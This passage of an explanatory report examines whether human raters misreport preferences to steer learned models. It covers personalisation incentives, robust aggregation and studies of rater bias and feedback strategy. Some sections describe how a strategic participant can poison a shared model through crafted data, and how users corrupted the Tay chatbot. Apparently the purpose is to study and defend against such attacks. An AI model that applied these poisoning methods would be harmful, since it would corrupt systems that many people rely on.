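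Even if 99 raters had the same preferences as rater 2, one liar could still make the model write B, gaining 0.25 while the other raters lost a total of about 12.4. A rule that protects the worst-off group instead of the worst-off individual makes this harder, since one person supplies only part of a group's data. An organised group could still lie in the same way.

The platform can't easily check a complaint, because clicks show the differences between a person's rewards but not how well off the person is overall. The students who needed to hear about the Pell Grant are the kind of people a maximin rule should protect, but their honest clicks could look the same as those of someone feigning dissatisfaction. In 2025, Kleine Buening and colleagues reviewed earlier methods for diverse preferences, which protected the worst-off, maximised welfare or followed voting rules, and reported that all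 of them assumed truthful feedback.

### Caring what other people's models say

Personalisation removes much less of the incentive to misreport preferences when raters want to influence other people. A campaigner against driving charges can get a personal model whose answers oppose the charges, but also wants everyone else to get such answers.

In the five-person example, suppose the person who prefers 0.8 also wants the other four models to be at 0.8. Their report has a weight of only s/N in each of those models. The table compares what they would have to report for each purpose if the scale had no limits and the other four people still reported 0.5.

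| Share of each model from the mean of all reports | Report that brings own model to 0.8 | Report that brings the other four to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 3.5 |
| 25% | 0.88 | 6.5 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 15.5 |
| 0% | 0.80 | Impossible |

As sharing decreases, a person who cares about their own model reports closer to the truth, but the campaigner needs a more extreme lie. On a scale from 0 to 1, a campaigner who cares only about the other models would report 1 at any level of sharing above zero. Less sharing still limits the damage, since reporting 1 instead of 0.8 moves each of the other models by 0.02 with 50% sharing and by 0.004 with 10% sharing.

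Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, study a more general version of this problem. Each person's model is trained to fit that person's data, with a penalty for differing from a shared model trained at the same time. They prove that for some simple kinds of model, anyone who supplies enough honest data gets roughly the personal model they want, whatever data the others supply.

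The same property can help a manipulator. Someone who supplies enough data consistent with a false set of preferences can make the system learn almost any personal model for them, and that model then pulls on the shared one. If the penalty is the squared distance between the two models, the pull grows with the distance without limit. In a test on recognising handwritten digits, one strategic participant among eleven took control of the shared model while supplying much less data than the others. The attack failed when the researchers changed the penalty to cap the strength of each person's pull.

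The manipulator in this test could create new examples as well as label them, whereas a rater usually judges pairs that someone else has chosen. The theory covers only fairly simple models, though it can apply to the last layer of a large network if the other layers stay fixed.

No method can fully protect the shared model from manipulation when honest people disagree. Farhadkhani and colleagues derive a lower bound on the worst-case error from earlier work on faulty participants in distributed training. With one manipulator among five people, no method can guarantee that the distance between the shared model and the honest people's average will be less than a quarter of the largest disagreement between any two honest people. If half or more of the participants are manipulators, no guarantee of this kind is possible.

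*Strategyproof Learning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2021) treats manipulation of other people's models as a problem of incentives. Its definition of honesty covers someone who wants the shared model to match their own views, or who wants to bring a particular other person's model closer to those views. The paper's system, Licchavi, puts a fixed limit on how strongly each person can pull on each parameter of the shared model, and people who have supplied little data pull more weakly.

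With plenty of data, this works much like a coordinate-wise median. In the five-person example, replacing the mean with the median would keep the shared value at 0.5 whatever the fifth person reported, so they couldn't affect the others. If their own model remained a fixed half-and-half blend, they would still exaggerate, because an honest report would give them 0.65 and a report of 1 would give them 0.75. Licchavi doesn't fix the blend. As someone supplies more data, their personal model follows those data more closely, so they have less and less reason to exaggerate.

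According to *Strategyproof Learning*, Licchavi is strategyproof under certain conditions, but it can't rule out gains from lying in every case. One condition is that each parameter's fit to a person's data doesn't depend on the other parameters, which is a strong requirement for a language model because its parameters work together. For a very large population, the paper instead gives a limit on how much closer a liar can get to their goal, which depends on how people's preferences vary.

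Even with a limit on each rater's influence, many raters who share a goal can act together, and they mainly affect people who have rated very little. In personalised systems, someone with a long record gets a model based mostly on their own data, but a newcomer starts with something close to the shared model. A campaign against driving charges could therefore have little effect on the models of people who rate answers every day and still change what most newcomers read.

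## What has been observed of motivated and strategic rating

Campaigners could gain by distorting a shared model, but this incentive doesn't show that real raters try to. Most of the evidence comes from related activities, such as labelling offensive posts, rating songs and playing bargaining games. It shows that people change their feedback when they think a machine is learning from it, but it is much weaker on whether paid raters give false comparisons.

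### What counts as evidence of strategy

Suppose 85% of raters who oppose driving charges choose the answer that favours drivers, while only 30% of those who support the charges do. The two groups may honestly want different things. Or their judgement may be motivated, so that an opponent of the charges is generous to weak arguments against them and sincerely finds the answer favouring drivers better written. Or some raters may be choosing an answer they think is worse because they want the model to learn from their choice.

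Politics predicts the clicks whether raters are honest, biased or strategic, so a correlation between politics and labels can't establish strategy. A strategic rater's clicks have to change with the rater's belief about their effect. A researcher could tell a random half of the opponents that their clicks will train a public model, and tell the other half that their clicks won't train any model. Raters who are honest or merely biased should click the same way in both groups. If 85% of the first group and 75% of the second choose the drivers' answer, the 10-point difference is a response to the expected effect.

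Even this result wouldn't prove that the extra clicks were false, since people who think their answers matter may read more carefully. To call the clicks misreports, the researcher also needs to know what the raters really think, for example from private ratings they have no reason to distort.

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues derive a similar test from a model of a user and a recommendation algorithm. A naive user responds to each item in whatever way they enjoy most at that moment. A strategic user chooses responses that maximise their total enjoyment over all T items, given what they believe about how the algorithm turns responses into recommendations. Only the strategic user's behaviour can therefore depend on T or on beliefs about the algorithm. If there is only one item, the two users behave identically.

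### Annotators' beliefs and their labels

The clearest evidence of how strongly labels vary with beliefs comes from research on offensive language. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 crowd workers in the United States rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts, then answer questions about their politics and attitudes. About 59% were liberal and 29% conservative. The table gives the correlations for posts with anti-Black content.

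| Annotator's trait | Correlation with "offensive" rating | Correlation with "racist" rating |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a scale of racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |

A correlation of −0.44 means that political leaning accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the annotators' racism ratings. Conservatives tended to give lower racism ratings, but they also tended to rate posts in African American English as more toxic.

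In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post got ratings from two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black workers. Annotators who scored high on racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but political leaning was no longer clearly associated with those ratings.

None of this is evidence that annotators rated strategically, because Sap and colleagues asked for people's own perceptions and didn't vary what annotators believed would happen to their ratings. An annotator who thinks a post is harmless and rates it that way is being honest, whatever others think of that opinion.

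Honest differences between raters can still affect a finished system. Sap and colleagues compared their annotators' ratings with scores from PerspectiveAPI, a widely used toxicity detector. For anti-Black posts, the detector's scores were closer to the ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs. The comparison doesn't explain why, but it shows that a slanted system doesn't by itself prove that somebody rigged the labels.

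Agreement among raters isn't proof of collusion either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions may change which answers raters reward, and that raters who share those conditions may err in the same direction. The paper presents this as a plausible, testable source of distortion, not an established effect. For example, 50 raters on a tight time limit might all favor shorter answers, and a developer looking for coalitions could mistake them for one.

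Shared errors also make a dataset less informative than one of the same size with independent errors. If the errors of 100 raters have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the average of their reports is only about as precise as the average of reports from nine independent raters.

### Listeners who thought a music player was learning

Cen and colleagues varied what people believed about the effect of their feedback. They built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking, skipping and restarting songs, and recruited 750 people from an online research panel. They removed 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed at least two attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was extreme, which left 657.

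Each participant had two listening sessions of five minutes. The player picked songs at random from a bank of 196 popular tracks and ignored everything the listener did. Only the instructions differed:

- Before the first session, the researchers told a random half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the other half that the study would learn what music the general population likes.
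- Before the second session, they told one random group that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes. They told another that it would pay more attention to how long people listened to each song. A third group got no information of this kind.

In the second session, listeners told that likes and dislikes counted rated an average of 11.7 songs, while those told that listening time counted rated 6.4. Listeners told neither fell in between, with 2.9 fewer ratings than the first group and 3.0 more than the second after adjustment for behaviour in the first session. The second group rated fewer songs even though its instructions didn't mention likes, so these listeners seem to have concluded for themselves that the buttons mattered less.

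Listeners who expected recommendations also gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. Cen and colleagues suggest that these listeners were sifting through the music quickly to train the algorithm instead of enjoying the songs they liked. People who used music recommendation services more than once a week, and so perhaps had more to gain, gave 4.7 extra ratings, compared with 1.5 among less frequent users.

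One result fits the strategic explanation less well. Cen and colleagues found that the effect of information about which actions counted did not differ significantly between listeners who expected recommendations and other listeners, although it should matter most to the first group. They call this surprising, and suggest that the first group already assumed likes were the best way to shape their recommendations.

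Another possibility is that some participants did what the instructions seemed to invite. Cen and colleagues reply that the promise of recommendations contained no hint about which actions the algorithm tracked, yet it changed several of them. That is a good reply, but the promise may also have made the session more interesting, and interested people click more.

### How much of the feedback was false

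The experiment measured how much feedback people gave, not whether it was honest. A listener who rates 12 songs instead of 6 may rate them all honestly, in which case the strategy helps the platform learn.

The evidence of false feedback comes from a survey after the experiment, which asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to an algorithm or "hide" things from it. One had given a thumbs-up during the experiment to a song they hated, because they loved the band and wanted more music like it. Another said they clicked "like" on YouTube videos they disliked and "dislike" on ones they enjoyed, so that the site wouldn't pigeonhole them. Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed to avoid hearing too many similar ones. Some kept several accounts, mainly to stop one taste from affecting the recommendations for another.

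About 47% of the answers described some kind of strategic behaviour. This figure is rough, because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions and reported a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. It also includes people who said nothing false, such as those who avoid clicking on an advertisement to prevent similar ones, so it doesn't measure how often people lie.

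Screening for attention didn't remove strategic behaviour, since participants who passed the attention checks still responded to what they had heard about the algorithm.

### From listeners to paid raters

Paid raters usually have less to gain from steering than these listeners did. The listeners expected personal recommendations, while a rater's clicks help train a model that everybody uses, and one rater among 1,000 hardly changes it. Raters who must judge every pair they receive can only change which answer they click on, whereas the listeners could also choose how much feedback to give. Cen and colleagues also told people which actions counted, while most real platforms leave users to work this out.

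The participants most like paid raters expected no recommendations and believed they were teaching a system about the general population. They gave less feedback overall, but the study found no sign that they cared less about which actions counted. People may therefore adapt their feedback to a learning system even if they expect nothing in return. Cen and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to higher-stakes settings, such as news recommendation or labour marketplaces.

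They also describe a problem for platforms that compare two versions of an algorithm. If users click "like" more often under the new version, they may enjoy it more, or they may enjoy it less and be trying to correct it. A developer who retrains a language model every week faces the same ambiguity. If raters start to favour drivers more strongly after an update, their opinions may have changed, or the new model's answers may have become more favourable to the charges, leading raters to exaggerate in response.

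For the same reason, past clicks can't show whether a new rule would make raters honest. Freeman and colleagues' tests on football forecasts shared this limitation.

### Giving up money to train an AI

A rater who steers a model may have to give something up, such as accuracy-based pay. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), Treiman, Ho and Kool tested whether people would do this. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

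Each participant responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half from an AI and half from other people. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted those of $3 or less as unfair. They told a random half of the participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. After exclusions, 110 people were in this group and 103 in the control group.

The people who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers, but treated fair offers like everyone else did. The difference for unfair offers was about 0.36 standard deviations, by a rough calculation from the published test statistic.

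These participants may have rejected unfair offers to get better ones for themselves later, so Treiman and colleagues recruited another 339 participants and added a third group, which was told that the AI would face only other people. This group still rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and about as many as the group that expected to face the AI. By the same rough calculation, the differences from the control group were between 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations. In this experiment, both training groups also rejected somewhat more fair offers than the control group, mainly those of $4.

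This experiment comes close to a test of steering because the researchers randomised what people believed about the effect of their choices. People changed their choices in response, at a cost to themselves. Participants who trained an AI for others could not gain an influence rating or extra pay by rejecting an offer. They cared how the AI would treat other people, as a campaigner might when helping to train a model they never use.

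A system that learned from their choices would also overestimate how often people turn down low offers when no AI is learning from them.

Several features of the study limit what it can show about raters:

- Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. Rejecting an offer of $3 therefore cost at most 15 cents, and only if the computer picked that round.
- A webcam icon reminded the training groups that an AI was learning from them, and the control group never saw it. Some people may have acted on principle because they felt watched.
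- Participants didn't know how the AI would learn from their choices. They may have had very different ideas about what a rejection would teach it.
- Those who trained an AI for strangers may have hoped that the strangers would do the same for them. Treiman and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

Splitting $10 fairly is also a goal that many people share, but on driving charges, raters who are equally willing to make sacrifices would push a model in opposite directions. Treiman and colleagues point out that even people who agree that an AI should be fair may disagree about what fairness requires.

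### When the behaviour becomes a habit

In five follow-up experiments, reported in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), Treiman, Ho and Kool again found that people changed their choices to make an AI fairer, whether or not they could benefit. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news article from Arts & Sciences at WashU, the researchers' university.

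In the follow-up, the researchers also invited participants to play again and told them that no AI would learn from their responses this time. Those who had previously trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become habitual.

Habit can make strategic raters hard to identify. Suppose a platform switches off training for a week, tells its raters, and looks for people whose clicks change. Someone who has spent months favouring one side may continue out of habit, and the platform would wrongly conclude that their earlier clicks were honest. A better test would randomly assign new raters to two groups, one that believes from the start that its clicks will train the model and one that doesn't, and compare their clicks.

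Habit also makes misreports harder to define. If a rater has exaggerated for so long that they now do it without thinking about the model, the original motive explains their behaviour, but they no longer respond to incentives, so a new rule that made lying unprofitable might have little effect on them at first.

### Lies for access and cautious forecasts

The evidence on weight-seeking raters comes from people who wanted work or had to publish forecasts. Hao and Duan cite research in which a substantial number of Mechanical Turk workers answered screening questions by claiming demographic characteristics, experience or devices they didn't have. Hao and Duan attribute the false answers to a wish for better-paid tasks.

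These workers lied about themselves, not about which of two answers was better. Their behaviour supports the assumption that some crowd workers will misreport for money when nobody can check the answer. It doesn't show that they would distort comparisons to raise an accuracy weight. That would be harder, because an outcome or an audit may expose them.

False screening answers can damage preference data, especially when a developer is looking for a small group. Suppose a developer wants to hear from lorry drivers, who make up 5% of the available workers. If every lorry driver applies truthfully and 10% of the other workers pretend to be one, about two-thirds of the people who pass the screening are impostors. The developer may believe that the model reflects lorry drivers' views when it mostly reflects other people's guesses about them. Methods that protect minorities or train a model for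 each group depend on correctly identifying which group each rater belongs to.

Weather forecasters are the other standard example. They tend to overstate the chance of rain, which is known as the "wet bias". Hao and Duan present this as an attempt to gain influence over a combined forecast, but Roughgarden and Schrijvers attributed it to people's dislike of unexpected rain.

The second motive is enough to produce the bias without any interest in influence. Suppose a forecaster wants to minimise the squared error of the forecast, but counts errors on rainy days c times as heavily as errors on dry ones. If the true chance of rain is p, the forecaster's best report is

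cp / (cp + 1 − p)

A forecaster who minds unexpected rain about 6.3 times as much as an unexpected dry day (c ≈ 6.3) would report a 25% chance of rain when p is 5%.

The two explanations need different remedies. If forecasters exaggerate to gain weight, a platform can stop them by updating weights with a proper scoring rule. If they exaggerate to avoid complaints, the same rule will work only if they care enough about weight to put up with the complaints. Raters might have similar motives. Someone who labels borderline answers as harmful may fear being blamed for missing a dangerous one and have no interest in their share of influence. The wet bias is therefore stronger evidence that experts shade their reports than that they do so to gain influence.

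### Users who trained a chatbot to be offensive

The best-known case of users corrupting a deployed system predates preference training for language models. In 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was supposed to learn from conversations. Treiman and colleagues recount that users deliberately trained it to be racist, sexist and antisemitic, and that Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours because of its offensive tweets.

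Tay shows that some people will make an effort to distort a public system when they can see the results. It is weaker evidence about raters, because users taught Tay through conversation rather than by choosing between pairs of answers. They also seem to have been motivated less by personal benefit than the theory of steering raters assumes. Some may have wanted a chatbot with those views, while others probably enjoyed embarrassing Microsoft. A rule that makes lying unprofitable offers little protection against people who simply want to cause damage.

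Tay's failure was also easy to recognise because its tweets were public and shocking, and they appeared within hours. A model that gradually became a little more sympathetic to drivers would attract much less attention.

### Why a confirmed case would be hard to establish

None of these studies traces false comparisons by strategic raters into a deployed language model. Sun and colleagues simulated the misreports in their fine-tuning experiments, and the researchers who studied leaderboards and Community Notes also used simulated misreports. But the absence of a traced case is only weak evidence that raters are honest, because even a successful campaign might leave no clear sign.

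To confirm that strategic raters had changed a model, an investigator would have to show that they clicked against their real opinions, that they did so because of the effect they expected, and that the model changed as a result. The clicks alone can't establish the first point, because a dishonest rater can imitate an honest one. Repeating a question doesn't establish it either, because raters may contradict themselves when they have no settled preference, as Ghafouri and colleagues found.

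An experiment that varied whether raters believe their clicks will train the model could provide better evidence, but it would need a lot of data if few raters exaggerate. Suppose honest raters choose A over B 73% of the time, and those who know that their clicks will train the model exaggerate and choose it 80% of the time. A company would need about 570 independent clicks in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. If only one rater in 20 exaggerates, the share of clicks for A rises by just 0.35 percentage points, and the company would need about 250,000 clicks in each group.

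The experiment is also difficult in practice, because raters hired to train an AI may not believe a message saying that their clicks won't be used. The company would have to either pay for labels it has promised not to train on or deceive its workers.

A change in policy could provide a natural experiment. Suppose an app announces that it will start training on users' ratings, and the share of drivers who choose the pro-driver answer then rises from 75% to 82%. If the drivers' ratings of recipes stay the same, they probably haven't just become more careful raters in general. But news about the charges might have come out in the same week, or the announcement might have persuaded more campaigners to take part. To rule out these explanations, an investigator would have to follow the same users over time and compare them with users of an app that made no announcement.

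Instructions from an employer can produce the same signs as a coalition. If a company tells its raters to prefer answers that take no side on road charges, a rater may choose the neutral answer despite preferring another, and hundreds of colleagues may do the same on the same day. The company is responsible for the resulting slant, but an investigator who saw the clicks and not the guidelines could easily blame the raters.

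Showing that the suspects' clicks changed the model is a separate task. The model's answers about driving charges can also change because the developer altered the training text, the mix of prompts or the penalty for drift. The developer could train a second model without the suspects' clicks and compare the two. Outsiders usually can't do this, because they have neither the clicks nor the rater identities. The comparison also can't reveal the raters' motives, because it measures only the influence of their clicks. If the suspects were honest cyclists who disagreed with everyone else, removing their clicks would change the model just as much.
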